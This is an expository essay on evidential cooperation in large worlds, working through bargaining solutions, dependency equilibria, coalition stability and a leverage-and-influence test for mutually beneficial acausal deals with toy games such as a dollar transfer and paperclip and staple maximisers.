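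### How much Bob should send

Suppose the policy has Bob sending t dollars, and each player has an influence of 0.5 on the other. Alice expects to gain 0.5t − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − t, so neither expects to lose if t is between $2.00 and $2.50. Pareto optimality doesn't narrow this range, because every extra cent is better for Alice and worse for Bob.

Finnveden suggests that the most natural policy may be the one that gives both players the same expected gain. Setting 0.5t − 1 equal to 2.5 − t gives a transfer of $2.33 and an expected gain of about 17 cents each. The Nash bargaining solution instead maximises the product of the players' gains, (0.5t − 1)(2.5 − t), which gives a transfer of $2.25.

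| Rule for choosing the transfer | Transfer | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice only breaks even | $2.00 | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| Most room for error about influence | $2.24 | $0.12 | $0.26 |
| Nash bargaining solution | $2.25 | $0.125 | $0.25 |
| Equal expected gains | $2.33 | $0.17 | $0.17 |
| Bob only breaks even | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.00 |
| Equal shares if both take part | $3.00 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |

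A fair division has to start from what each player expects to gain by joining. The last row looks fairest because both players end up with $2 if both take part, but Bob would do better by keeping the $3, since his sending the money makes Alice only 50 percentage points more likely to pay.

The $2.24 transfer makes the policy robust to both players' influences being somewhat below 0.5. It remains worthwhile for both players until their influences fall to about 0.447, whereas at $2.33, Bob should drop out once his influence falls below 0.467.

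Equalising expected gains is a problem when the agents' values have no common unit, because the result depends on how we scale each agent's gains. If we count each of Bob's dollars double, perhaps because he is poorer, the transfer that equalises the gains rises to $2.40. The Nash solution stays at $2.25, because doubling Bob's gain doubles the product of the gains for every transfer. There is no obvious exchange rate between, say, paperclips and happiness. Treutlein thinks that splitting the gains equally makes sense only if the players have something like money that is worth the same to each of them.

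Suppose Alice favours equal gains and Bob favours the Nash solution. In this game the disagreement costs little, because Alice can only pay or refuse. She pays, Bob sends $2.25, and she expects to gain about 12 cents instead of 17. But this assumes that her influence on him is still 0.5, so she has to describe her choice broadly enough to include people with other fairness rules. She also has to average over the transfers Bob might choose.

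If Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to transfer $2.25 or $2.33, she expects to gain about 15 cents. If she thinks he is as likely to settle on $1.50 as on $2.33, she expects to lose 4 cents and should refuse. So Alice can tolerate disagreement about fairness only if she expects Bob's transfer, given that he takes part, to average more than $2.

When both sides choose how much to contribute, both amounts depend on what each side would get without an agreement. In one of Treutlein's examples, the first player has 10 units of a resource and the second has 5. Each unit spent on the first player's values produces one unit of utility. Spending on the second player's values has diminishing returns, and either player must spend x²/2 units of the resource to produce x units of utility. If each player spends everything on their own values, their utilities are 10 and 3.16. Under the Nash solution,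 each spends about 1.85 units on the second player's values and the rest on the first's, which raises the utilities to 11.3 and 3.85.

If the second player compared their utilities directly and preferred equal gains, he would instead spend about 2.05 on his own values. With the first player still following the Nash solution, their utilities would be 11.1 and 3.95. Both would still be much better off than without cooperation, and almost nothing would be wasted.

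In other games, players can agree on the rule and still get a bad outcome. Suppose each player can either divide one unit of value freely between the two of them, or give one player 2 units while the other loses 1. The Nash solution gives each player a total of 1. They can reach it by both dividing evenly, by both giving the other 2 units and losing 1 themselves, or by both taking 2 units while the other loses 1. But if one player takes 2 units and the other divides evenly, the first ends up with 2.5 and the second with −0.5, which is worse for the second than no deal. Treutlein expects such cases to be rare, because they require both players to face exactly the same constant rate of exchange, and he expects the even division to stand out when they do occur.

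### Bargaining with no one to bargain with

Treutlein models ECL as bargaining, even though nobody negotiates in it, partly because agents have to select a compromise somehow. He also thinks that a bargaining solution based on simple principles could be a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

In his model each player is a universe with a civilisation in it. A player's type consists of its values and what it can do for its own and other values. The players have incomplete information: each knows its own type but has only probabilities for the others' types. A policy α assigns an action to each type. If there are n players, the expected utility of the policy for a player of type t is

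EU_t(α) = α_{t,t} + (n − 1) Σ_{t′} p(t′ | t) α_{t′,t},

where α_{t′,t} is the utility that a player of type t′ produces for type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type t gives to any other player's being of type t′. The first term is what the player does for itself, which hardly matters if n is large. The sum covers all types, including the player's own.

A bargaining problem also needs a disagreement point, the outcome that follows if the players reach no compromise. If d_t is type t's expected utility at the disagreement point and x_t is its expected utility under the policy, the Nash solution maximises the product of the terms (x_t − d_t)^{ν_t}. Each weight ν_t is the prior probability of type t, a weighting that Harsanyi and Selten derived in 1972 for a two-player version of the problem. With these weights, splitting one type into two identical ones doesn't change the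 solution.

The model assumes that each player's utility is a sum of contributions from the different universes, and that it depends only on types, not on which universe a contribution comes from. It also assumes that there are finitely many players, that they share a common prior over types, and that this is common knowledge. Finally, the players must be able to commit to a compromise without later learning anything that would change it.

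Beliefs about types can greatly affect how much there is to divide. Treutlein considers two types that are equally common overall, but players of each type think other players are more likely to share their own type. The gains then depend on how quickly returns to resources diminish. The table, calculated from his formulas, shows each type's gain under the Nash solution as a percentage of what it would get on its own. The logarithmic case assumes a billion units of resources.

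| Probability that another player is of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

A type that thinks the other type is rare expects little help from it and also gives it little help. With square-root returns, the gains from cooperation therefore fall roughly in proportion to the square of the other type's probability. With logarithmic returns, they fall much more slowly.

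One reason for the players to choose the Nash solution is that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of principles. No one ends up worse off than at the disagreement point, and no one could do better without someone else doing worse. Relabelling the players, rescaling someone's utility, or removing options the players wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome. Models of actual bargaining also support the Nash solution. If two players take turns making offers, with a small chance each time that the talks break down, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as that chance approaches zero.

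The best-known alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives players gains in proportion to the most that each could have gained. It also yields $2.25 in the dollar game, but Treutlein objects to how it treats players with the same values. If three players divide one unit of surplus and two of them want the same thing, it gives only half of the surplus to the values those two share. The Nash solution gives those values two thirds, as if each player had received a third.

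Treutlein also argues against choosing the compromise by a method of scaling utilities. One such method, suggested by Oesterheld, is to scale every utility function to the same variance and then add them up. Treutlein describes a game in which the first player can give up 1 unit to provide 3 to the second, while the second can't help the first. Their utilities already have the same variance over the possible outcomes, so the sum is highest if the first player makes the sacrifice and gets nothing back. He agrees that everyone has to maximise the same weighted sum to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, at least if the trade-offs are smooth. But he would choose the outcome first and work out the weights from it.

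None of this proves that distant agents would choose the Nash solution. Treutlein found more than ten times as many papers on Google Scholar for it as for its rival, but he admits that it benefited from coming first and from Nash's fame. He calls his argument an informal judgement about psychological plausibility. I think it makes the Nash solution a good guess at what human economists would choose, but a weaker one for agents with a very different history of ideas.

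### Which deals agents could rationally carry out

Even if everyone can identify the Nash solution, they need a reason to do their part. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium each player's action is best given what the others do, and a player's choice is no evidence about theirs. If values add up across universes, the only equilibrium of this kind is for everyone to optimise naively. Treutlein therefore uses dependency equilibria, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which any action that a player might take has at least as high an expected utility, conditional on taking it, as any alternative. (For actions with probability zero, the definition uses a series of distributions that approach the equilibrium and give every action some probability.)

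He proves that any policy is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as under naive optimisation. The Nash solution with naive optimisation as its disagreement point meets this condition, but so do many other policies. In the dollar game, the theorem covers every transfer from $1 to $5. The range is this wide because the theorem lets us choose the players' beliefs. The proof assumes that anyone who abandons the policy expects all the others to do the same, which amounts to perfect influence. With an influence of 0.5, only transfers from $2.00 to $2.50 remain. So the theorem shows that some coherent beliefs would support the deal, but agents still have to ask whether those beliefs are reasonable.

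The disagreement point is harder to choose, because ECL involves no negotiations that could fail. Naive optimisation is an obvious candidate, but Nash also considered letting players strengthen their bargaining position by choosing what they would do without a deal. In Treutlein's example, both players get 3 in the ordinary equilibrium. The second player can threaten an action that would lower its own payoff by 1 and the first player's by 6. The resulting bargain gives the first player 2.5, less than the 3 it would get without bargaining. This outcome is also a dependency equilibrium.

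Rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to threats, and in ECL nobody can make one openly. A comment in *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* tentatively suggests that commitment races, in which agents rush to commit to a tough position before others do, don't make much sense in ECL. Treutlein also expects threats to matter less than in ordinary bargaining. But he sees no sharp boundary between ECL and acausal trade, and an agent's commitments might affect what it can infer about others. The question doesn't arise in the dollar game, because the worst either player can do to the other is send nothing.

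### A deal at a third party's expense

With three agents, naive optimisation can be the wrong benchmark even if nobody makes threats. Finnveden shows this with a game in which agents i, j and k each have a button. If i presses, i and k each lose $1 and j gains $3. If j presses, j and k each lose $1 and i gains $3. If k presses, k loses $1 and i and j each gain $1. The agents can also transfer money to one another, dollar for dollar. Before any transfers, the results are as follows.

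| Who presses | i | j | k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| i and j | +$2 | +$2 | −$2 |
| All three | +$3 | +$3 | −$3 |

If all three press, they have $3 between them. i and j need $2 each to do at least as well as they could without k, and k needs at least $0 to do as well as if nobody had cooperated. That adds up to at least $4, so under any three-way deal, either i and j would rather have left k out or k would rather that nobody had cooperated.

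Taken literally, the procedure works here. All three could press, and i and j could then send k $2 each, leaving everyone with $1 instead of the nothing they get under naive optimisation. But i can reason that if it follows a procedure that cooperates with j and ignores k, j will probably do the same, and i and j will get $2 each. Finnveden thinks this is more likely, unless the game is part of a larger setting in which agents have reason to treat k fairly.

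The procedure wrongly assumes that if an agent doesn't cooperate, the others probably won't either. This is plausible for Alice and Bob, because neither has anyone else to deal with. But k would welcome it if its refusal made the others refuse. Instead, k should expect to lose $2 by refusing, because i and j will press their buttons anyway.

This suggests a better argument for k to help. If i and j will cooperate whatever k does, k's help may be evidence that they will compensate k. Suppose k presses too, and i and j each send it 75 cents. Then i and j have $2.25 each and k loses $1.50 instead of $2, so all three are better off than if k had stayed out. Finnveden doesn't know how to build this reasoning into a general procedure, or whether k could reasonably treat its help as evidence that it will be compensated. The benchmark would have to be the deal i and j would make without k, so agents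 would need to predict some deals before evaluating others.

Treutlein treats the same problem as one of coalitional stability. An outcome is stable if no group of players could make all its members better off by leaving the deal and cooperating among themselves. Economists call the set of stable outcomes the core. The Nash solution can lie outside the core even if no one suffers from the others' cooperation. In one of his games, three players get 3 each on their own, and the first two can raise each other to 5. These two can also help the third player a good deal, but the third can do very little for them. The Nash solution for all three gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the first two would do better by leaving and cooperating only with each other.

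In Treutlein's model, a stable outcome always exists if values add up across universes and the players outside a coalition may make any efficient compromise among themselves but may not use threats. That outcome may still leave someone worse off than under naive optimisation. In a game much like that of i, j and k, naive optimisation gives the players 5, 5 and 15. A deal among all three could give them 6, 6 and 17, but the first two can get 8 each by cooperating with each other, which leaves the third with 5. Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using naive optimisation as the disagreement point.

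He suggests using what each player could get by acting alone if the others made whichever efficient compromises were worst for it. This lowers the third player's benchmark from 15 to 5. In Finnveden's game, it lowers k's benchmark from $0 to −$2 and leaves i's and j's at $0. Treutlein says this would lead to a stable solution, but it doesn't seem to be enough. The Nash solution with these benchmarks gives i and j about $1.67 each, so they would still prefer the $2 they can each get without k. In the game where the Nash solution gave 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, the benchmark stays at 3 for everyone, so the unstable solution doesn't change. Lowering the benchmark for an agent whom others can leave out doesn't help unless the benchmark also reflects what those others could achieve together.

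### Guesses, rough versions and rival procedures

Another of Finnveden's doubts about the procedure is that the argument for it is neatest if everyone knows what everyone else believes, but real agents would have to make wild guesses about others' beliefs, and about what others believe about others' beliefs. Treutlein considers his own assumptions of common knowledge and a common prior unrealistic for humans, and he isn't sure how far ECL breaks down without them. He mentions a weaker condition, common p-belief, in which everyone assigns a fact at least probability p, assigns at least probability p to everyone doing so, and so on.

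A partial reply is that small errors in describing the situation change the Nash solution only slightly, but even a small change can make an agent drop out. Suppose Bob thinks that both influences are 0.5 and sends $2.25, while Alice's influence is really 0.45. She still expects to gain about a cent. If her influence were 0.4, she would expect to lose 10 cents and would refuse. There is more room for error when there is more to gain. If both influences were 0.8, any transfer between $1.25 and $4 would benefit both, so Bob could be quite far off and Alice would still take part.

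Gloor's discussion of cooperation heuristics for CLR helps a little with the doubt about rough and refined versions of the procedure. He expects agents of limited intelligence to need simple rules, and thinks these can work if people choose and follow them diligently. He also warns that it isn't enough for everyone to take actions that are merely positive for the compromise. People who take shortcuts tend to pick projects that most value systems favour. They then miss the rare occasions when they are well placed to help a value system that is hard to benefit, so its adherents can lose out even though everyone's actions look cooperative.

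So an agent who uses a rough version of the procedure should ask why it is rough. If she has limited time and has simplified everyone's interests to the same degree, a more capable agent may be doing the same thing with better tools. But if the simplification favours her, she is making the Straightforwardists' mistake. Finnveden says a humbler version of ECL might work even if this procedure doesn't, but he doesn't develop one.

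He also worries that agents, instead of following the procedure or optimising naively, could look for another cooperative procedure that serves them better. His essay mostly sets this option aside. For example, Bob might follow the procedure except that he sends $2.01 instead of $2.25, which saves him 24 cents. But if this kind of reasoning leads Alice to hold out for better terms too, his influence on her falls, and a fall from 0.5 to 0.45 costs him 25 cents.

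Bob's exception for himself fails much as Dennis's did. The rule that i and j use against k doesn't fail in this way, because i and j have the same reason to adopt it and lose nothing if k doesn't. Agents who consider such rules would have to work out which coalitions are likely to form before settling on any terms, and Treutlein expects this to make ECL even harder to carry out.

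## Calculating whether both sides gain

In the dollar game, any transfer between $2.00 and $2.50 benefits both players if each has an influence of 0.5 on the other. With an influence of 0.4, no transfer would benefit both, because Alice would gain only if it were more than $2.50 and Bob only if it were less than $2.00. So agents have to find out whether any terms would benefit both sides before they consider which terms are fair. Finnveden derives a test for this, first for two agents and then for two large populations.

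### Two agents

Suppose that under a joint policy, Alice gives up l_A so that Bob gains g_B, and Bob gives up l_B so that Alice gains g_A. Bob can scale his part by any factor k, so that he gives up k × l_B and Alice gains k × g_A.

If Alice takes part, she loses l_A for certain, and Bob becomes more likely to do his part by c_AB. She therefore expects to come out ahead if

c_AB × k × g_A > l_A.

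Bob expects to come out ahead if

c_BA × g_B > k × l_B.

Alice's condition puts a floor under k and Bob's puts a ceiling on it:

l_A / (c_AB × g_A) < k < (c_BA × g_B) / l_B.

A suitable k exists exactly when the floor is below the ceiling. Rearranging that gives

c_AB × c_BA × (g_A / l_B) × (g_B / l_A) > 1.

Alice's leverage is g_B / l_A, the gain she can give Bob divided by what she gives up to do so. Bob's leverage is g_A / l_B. A deal is possible if the product of the two influences and the two leverages is greater than 1.

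We can call this product the score. In the dollar game it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 5 = 1.25. The score also equals the ceiling divided by the floor, which here is $2.50 / $2.00 = 1.25. So a score barely above 1 means a deal exists, but its terms have to be almost exactly right.

A score above 1 is enough for both agents to gain as long as either of them can scale their help. If neither can, they may not both gain. For example, if Bob can only send exactly $1 or nothing, the score is still 1.25, but $1 is too little for Alice to gain. When both offers have a fixed size, each agent has to check their own condition separately.

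The same reasoning covers agents who can't repay each other directly. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, describe three very similar agents in a circle. Agent A can keep $1 or give B $4 by clapping her hands. B can keep $1 or give C $5 by whirring her antenna, and C can keep $2 or give A $7 by stamping her wheel. No two of them could make a deal on their own. But if each sees her choice as keeping money or giving it, A's giving is evidence that C will give money to A.

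A should give if her influence on C is more than 1/7, B if her influence on A is more than 1/4, and C if her influence on B is more than 2/5. So if the three influences are equal, they have to be above 0.4 for all three to give. If the agents could scale their gifts, the product of the three influences and the three leverages would only have to be more than 1. The leverages are 4, 5 and 3.5, which multiply to 70, so equal influences above about 0.24 would be enough.

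### Paperclips and staples

In Finnveden's main example, Alice wants as many paperclips as possible, anywhere in the universe. In her world, a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob, who is far away, wants as many staples as possible, and in his world both cost $6. Each has an influence of 0.1 on the other.

Alice can make six staples for every paperclip she gives up, so her leverage is 6. Bob can make one paperclip for every staple he gives up, so his is 1. The score is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 6 = 0.06, which is far too low for both to gain. Alice would want Bob to make more than ten paperclips for each one she gives up, since her taking part makes him only 10 percentage points more likely to make them. Bob would be willing to make fewer than 0.6 paperclips for each one she gives up. With these leverages, two lone agents would need an influence of about 0.41 in each direction.

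Now suppose there are a great many paperclip maximisers in Alice's situation ("clippers") and staple maximisers in Bob's ("staplers"). If Alice follows the procedure, each other clipper is 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, and each stapler is 10 points more likely. Likewise, if Bob follows it, the increase is 20 points for each other stapler and 10 points for each clipper.

Suppose there are a million clippers and a million staplers. If Alice follows the procedure, she should expect about 200,000 additional clippers to follow it, each giving up a paperclip. She cares about those paperclips as much as her own, so they are a loss to her. She should also expect 100,000 additional staplers to take part, each making k paperclips. Her own lost paperclip is negligible, so she gains if 100,000k is more than 200,000, that is, if k is more than 2.

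If Bob follows the procedure, he should expect 100,000 additional clippers to make six staples each, or 600,000 in all, and 200,000 additional staplers to give up k staples each, so he gains if k is less than 3. At k = 2.5, Alice expects 50,000 more paperclips than under naive optimisation, and Bob expects 100,000 more staples.

The deal that failed between two agents now benefits both sides because most of the losses are no longer certain, although nobody's influence on the other side has increased. With only two agents, Alice gives up her paperclip for certain in exchange for a 10-point rise in the probability of a benefit. In the large population, nearly all of her loss is what other clippers give up, and her choice raises the probability of each of those losses by only 20 points.

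In general, let n_A be the number of clippers and n_B the number of staplers. Let c_AA be a clipper's influence on each other clipper and c_BB a stapler's influence on each other stapler. Taking part is good for Alice if

n_B × c_AB × k × g_A > n_A × c_AA × l_A,

and good for Bob if

n_A × c_BA × g_B > n_B × c_BB × k × l_B.

Each condition again limits k on one side. Multiplying the two left-hand sides together, and the two right-hand sides, makes k and both population sizes cancel. A suitable k exists exactly when

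(c_AB × c_BA) / (c_AA × c_BB) × (g_A / l_B) × (g_B / l_A) > 1.

This is the two-agent condition with the left-hand side divided by c_AA × c_BB. In the example, this gives 0.01 / 0.04 × 1 × 6 = 1.5, which equals the ceiling of 3 divided by the floor of 2.

If the clippers were exact copies of one another, and so were the staplers, c_AA and c_BB would both be 1, and the score would fall back to 0.06 no matter how many agents there were. The deal depends on agents with the same values being imperfectly correlated.

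Treutlein derives a condition parallel to Finnveden's from his bargaining model. A compromise is good for a type if it gains more from other types' cooperation than it loses because players of its own type compromise too. The gains are proportional to the probability that another player belongs to one of those other types, and the losses to the probability that another player belongs to its own. Treutlein's probabilities can include doubts about whether the others reason similarly enough to count, so they cover both the numbers and the influence in Finnveden's version. The agreement suggests that the algebra is right, but both derivations assume that value adds up across the universe.

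### What population size changes

Population size affects the terms of the deal. If there are twice as many staplers as clippers, Alice can expect 200,000 additional staplers to make k paperclips each, so she needs k to be more than 1. Bob must count 400,000 additional staplers giving up k staples each, so he needs k to be less than 1.5. Each stapler gives half as much as before, but the staplers as a group still make between two and three paperclips for every one the clippers give up.

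Finnveden points out that a deal can be made lopsided enough to make up for greater numbers on one side. With ten times as many clippers as staplers, k would have to be between 20 and 30. If the staplers can't each make that many paperclips, the clippers can reduce their own contribution instead.

The population sizes cancel only if both groups are large. In a small group, an agent's own sacrifice is a noticeable part of the total, and her influence on herself is 1. Finnveden suggests in a footnote handling this by counting Alice as a member of her own group when averaging her influence over it. His formula gives the total, so one divides it by n_A to get the average. With n clippers, the average is (0.2 × (n − 1) + 1) / n. The table applies this to the paperclip example with equal numbers on both sides.

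| Agents on each side | Average influence on one's own group | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.280 | 0.77 |
| 18 | 0.244 | 1.004 |
| 100 | 0.208 | 1.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.200 | 1.50 |

A deal first becomes possible with 18 agents on each side. If the number of staplers is enormous, nine clippers are enough.

### Relative influence and leverage

One can also write the large-population condition as

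(c_AB / c_AA) × (c_BA / c_BB) × (g_A / l_B) × (g_B / l_A) > 1.

The first two fractions compare an agent's influence on those with other values to its influence on those who share its values. Only these ratios matter. Suppose every influence in the paperclip example were a hundredth as strong, so that Alice's influence was 0.002 on each clipper and 0.001 on each stapler. She would then expect 2,000 additional clippers and 1,000 additional staplers to take part. Her costs and benefits would both be a hundredth of what they were, so k would still have to be between 2 and 3.

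So having only a tiny influence on any particular stranger is no objection to ECL, at least in a large enough population. A better objection is that we have far less influence on strangers with different values than on strangers who share ours.

Finnveden expects both ratios to be below 1 in most cases, since agents should generally have more influence on agents who are more like them. He also regroups the terms to compare how much influence the two groups have on the same target, which gives c_BA / c_AA and c_AB / c_BB. One of these ratios could be above 1 if, say, the clippers' views on decision theory led them to assign much higher correlations than the staplers do. But those high estimates would also be in the denominator of the other ratio and lower it. He is fairly convinced that the product is below 1 in all reasonable situations. He hasn't proved it, because the four influences describe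 different agents' beliefs and he hasn't worked out what conditions those beliefs would have to meet.

If the product of the ratios is below 1, leverage has to make up for it. The table gives the combined leverage (Alice's times Bob's) that a deal requires when both sides have the same ratio.

| Influence on other values ÷ influence on same values | Combined leverage must exceed |
| --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 4 |
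| 1/3 | 9 |
| 1/10 | 100 |

The paperclip example has a combined leverage of 6, which is enough for both sides to gain in the first row but not in the second. If DiGiovanni is right that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values, real deals may need a combined leverage closer to the value in the last row, or higher.

The high leverage in the paperclip example comes from a difference in relative prices. Staples are six times cheaper relative to paperclips in Alice's world than in Bob's, which economists call comparative advantage. Suppose Bob's prices were the same as Alice's, at $6 for a paperclip and $1 for a staple. Her leverage would still be 6, but he would have to give up six staples to make one paperclip, so his leverage would be 1/6. The combined leverage would then be 1, and a deal would be impossible with ratios below 1.

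Wealth alone doesn't increase an agent's leverage. If everything in Bob's world became a thousand times cheaper, he could make many more paperclips, but he would still give up one staple for each.

### A symmetric check

Chi and Aldred's introduction to ECL also has a numerical model in which everyone faces the same choice, so there is no k to find. Of the model's million agents, 10,000, including you, share your values, and the other 990,000 have values you are neutral about. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth spread evenly over what all million agents value. Your choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.002 if it shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't.

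If you keep the dollar, you can expect about 20 like-minded agents to do the same, so about $21 in total goes toward your values.

If you cooperate, 1% of your $3, or three cents, goes to your own values. The 20 like-minded agents who now cooperate together contribute another 60 cents. You can also expect 990 additional cooperators among the agents with other values, who add $29.70 at three cents each. The total is about $30, so you should cooperate.

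This fits the general pattern. Cooperating produces three times as much value as not cooperating, and your influence on the others is half your influence on those who share your values. Three times a half is 1.5, and $30 is a little less than 1.5 times $21. You would no longer gain from cooperating if the ratio of influences fell below about 0.34.

Chi and Aldred add that the absolute level of influence stops mattering once the population is large enough. The table uses their model to show how large that is, with the ratio of influences fixed at one half and the share of like-minded agents at 1%.

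| Number of agents | Influence on same values | Influence on other values | Value if you keep the dollar | Value if you cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0.002 | 0.001 | $21 | $30 |
| 1 million | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | $3.00 | $3.06 |
| 1 million | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | $1.20 | $0.33 |
| 1 billion | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | $201 | $303 |

With a million agents, cutting the influences to a tenth removes almost all the benefit of cooperating, and cutting them to a hundredth makes cooperation a clear mistake. With a billion agents, cooperation is worthwhile even at the weakest influences in the table. The population multiplied by the influence has to be large, because this product is the number of other agents whose choices one can expect to go along with one's own.

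Chi and Aldred also discuss some limitations of the model. With the original influences, a value system with fewer than about 1,000 adherents in the million doesn't benefit from mutual cooperation, so its adherents should keep their money. The model still assumes that a member of a large group has the usual influence on these adherents, even though they have a clear reason not to cooperate. At the other extreme, if more than a third of the agents share your values, more than $1 of your own $3 goes to those values, so cooperating is the better choice even without acausal reasons. The model also ignores the possibility that agents can do more for one another when their values are more diverse.

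### Why no exchange rate is needed

Finnveden's test can be applied without deciding how many staples a paperclip is worth, because Alice compares paperclips lost with paperclips gained, and Bob does the same with staples. If paperclips were counted in boxes of 100, l_A and g_A would both be divided by 100. Alice's leverage would go from 6 to 600 and Bob's from 1 to 0.01, but their combined leverage would still be 6, and k would still have to be between 2 and 3. When two agents' values have no common unit, one agent's leverage is therefore not very informative without the other's.

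The agents may need an exchange rate to choose a particular k within the range. They need one if they equalise expected gains, but not if they use the Nash bargaining solution, which gives k = 2.5 in any units.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that all its numbers are common knowledge. If they aren't, one side may do its part while the other doesn't. Suppose the staplers privately think their influence on one another is 0.3 instead of 0.2. They would accept only a k below 2, which is too little for the clippers, so the staplers make staples as usual. Clippers who don't know this will still give up paperclips for a deal that the staplers have rejected. Their estimate of c_AB was wrong because it assumed that staplers who followed the procedure would find an acceptable deal.

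Everyone in a group must also be in the same situation, including having the same beliefs about their influence. A clipper who thought her influence on other clippers was 0.3 would need k to be more than 3, so she would reject every deal the staplers could accept.

Differences in prices can make a possible deal look impossible. Suppose half of the million clippers live in worlds where staples cost $6, so their leverage is only 1. If every clipper gives up one paperclip, the average leverage on that side is 3.5 and the score is 0.875, which is too low. But a joint policy could exempt the clippers with expensive staples. Alice would then expect only 100,000 additional clippers to give up a paperclip, and k could be anywhere between 1 and 1.5. This assumes that the influences stay the same even though the two kinds of clipper now have different tasks.

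Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation could survive a lot of variation and uncertainty, though fair deals would be harder to find. He also allows for clippers who have a substantial probability, but not a certainty, of being in Alice's situation, and suggests that this may partly explain why they are imperfectly correlated.

Linear scaling can fail when help comes only in fixed amounts. Suppose each stapler can make exactly one paperclip or none, and each clipper can give up exactly one. If the populations are equal, k is 1, and Alice expects to lose 100,000 paperclips even though the score is 1.5. A large group can get around this by having only some of its members contribute. For example, if each clipper gives up a paperclip with 40% probability, the staplers make 2.5 paperclips for each one the clippers give up.

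Scaling can also fail because of diminishing returns, which tend to make small deals easier and large ones harder. Treutlein notes that if an agent has been optimising only for its own values, and its options vary smoothly, it can start helping others while losing almost nothing by its own values. Suppose each agent divides one unit of resources between the two sides' values, and the value it produces for each side is the square root of the resources it gives that side. If it gives away 1% of its resources, it loses 0.005 units of value and the other side gains 0.1, a leverage of about 20. If both sides do this, their combined leverage is about 400, which is enough even if both ratios of influence are 1/10. If each side gives away 10%, the combined leverage is only about 38, so the same agents should refuse.

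The 1% deal is worth very little to them, though. With equal populations, each side loses 0.005 for every additional member who takes part and can expect 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in return. The net gain is half a percent of what that member would have produced by naive optimisation. A score above 1 means some deal is possible, but a very small deal may not be worth much effort even if its score is high.

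Finally, the population sizes cancel only if Alice and Bob agree on them. Finnveden points out that they might rationally disagree, because each may treat its own existence as evidence that agents like itself are common. If clippers and staplers each think their own kind is 20% more numerous, the clippers need k to be more than 2.4 and the staplers need it to be less than 2.5, so a deal is barely possible. At 25%, the clippers need more than 2.5 and the staplers less than 2.4, so no deal is possible. Disagreement can also widen the range, though Finnveden thinks this is rarer. If each side believed the other was 25% more numerous, any k between 1.6 and 3.75 would suit them both.

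## Estimating how strongly the choices are correlated

In the paperclip example, we assumed that a clipper has an influence of 0.2 on each other clipper and 0.1 on each stapler. A real agent would have to estimate these numbers. Alice will never see what a stapler does, so she has to reason from what she knows about her own decision-making and what she can guess about other agents'. The trade condition makes this a little easier, because in a large population it depends only on the ratio of her influence on agents with other values to her influence on agents who share hers. However, researchers disagree about what that ratio is.

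### Influence that an agent can use

Suppose Alice gives money to a stranger because she feels generous. This is some evidence that distant agents with a similar temperament are giving too, so it counts towards her total acausal influence on them. But she can't use that influence to promote her values. If she gave because she thought "if I give, others will give", she would be acting on an acausal argument instead of a generous impulse, and her choice would be evidence mainly about agents who might act on the same argument. The calculation should therefore include only her relevant influence, which is the part that runs through reasoning about acausal influence.

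For example, suppose there are 1,000 distant agents, of whom 100 take acausal reasoning seriously. If Alice gives on impulse, each of the 1,000 is 5 percentage points more likely to give, so she can expect 50 additional gifts. If she gives because of the acausal argument, each of the 100 is, say, 20 points more likely to give, but she learns nothing about the other 900, so she can expect 20 additional gifts. If her own gift costs her $30 and each of theirs is worth $1 to her values, her total influence (50 gifts) seems to justify giving, but her relevant influence (20 gifts) doesn't.

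In a large universe, this loss of partners is less serious than it looks. Suppose half of the million clippers and a tenth of the million staplers take acausal reasoning seriously, and that the influences of 0.2 and 0.1 hold among those who do. Alice can then expect 100,000 additional clippers and 10,000 additional staplers to take part, so she needs each stapler to make more than 10 paperclips. Bob can expect 50,000 additional clippers to make six staples each and 20,000 additional staplers to give up k staples each, so he needs k to be less than 15. The ceiling is still one and a half times the floor, because ignoring acausal reasons only reduces the number of agents who count, and population sizes cancel in that ratio.

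These correlations do affect whose values Alice should help. If most staplers ignore acausal reasons while most agents who want thumbtacks take them seriously, she should put most of her help toward thumbtacks. So she needs to know what the agents who reason like her want, which may differ a lot from what agents in general want.

### Whether the correlation reaches agents with other values

On the optimistic view, which Oesterheld calls the orthogonality of instrumental rationality and values, how agents decide has little to do with what they want. People who disagree about what is valuable often agree about decision theory, which is some evidence for this view. If following the same decision theory is enough for two agents' choices to correlate, the choices of a clipper and a stapler who both follow EDT should correlate about as strongly as those of two clippers, and the ratio of the influences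 would be close to 1.

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim argues that two agents who share a decision theory will act alike only if they also process information in sufficiently similar ways and have come across compatible evidence. Otherwise they won't reach the same conclusion about whether their choices are correlated. Jim thinks people overestimate how often these conditions are all met. Alice might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood, or on whether she heard it from someone she admires, so even two versions of her on different days may not reach the same conclusion.

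Where two agents do match, Jim expects the reason to be a shared origin, meaning similar genes, experiences or architecture. Similarly, unrelated species sometimes evolve to look alike, but two animals that look and behave in exactly the same way are usually related. In Jim's example, Alice plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch, either against herself before lunch or against a random superrational agent from the multiverse. Most people would bet that her earlier self is the better match. Because a shared origin also shapes what agents want, finding out that someone's choices match Alice's is evidence that they share her values.

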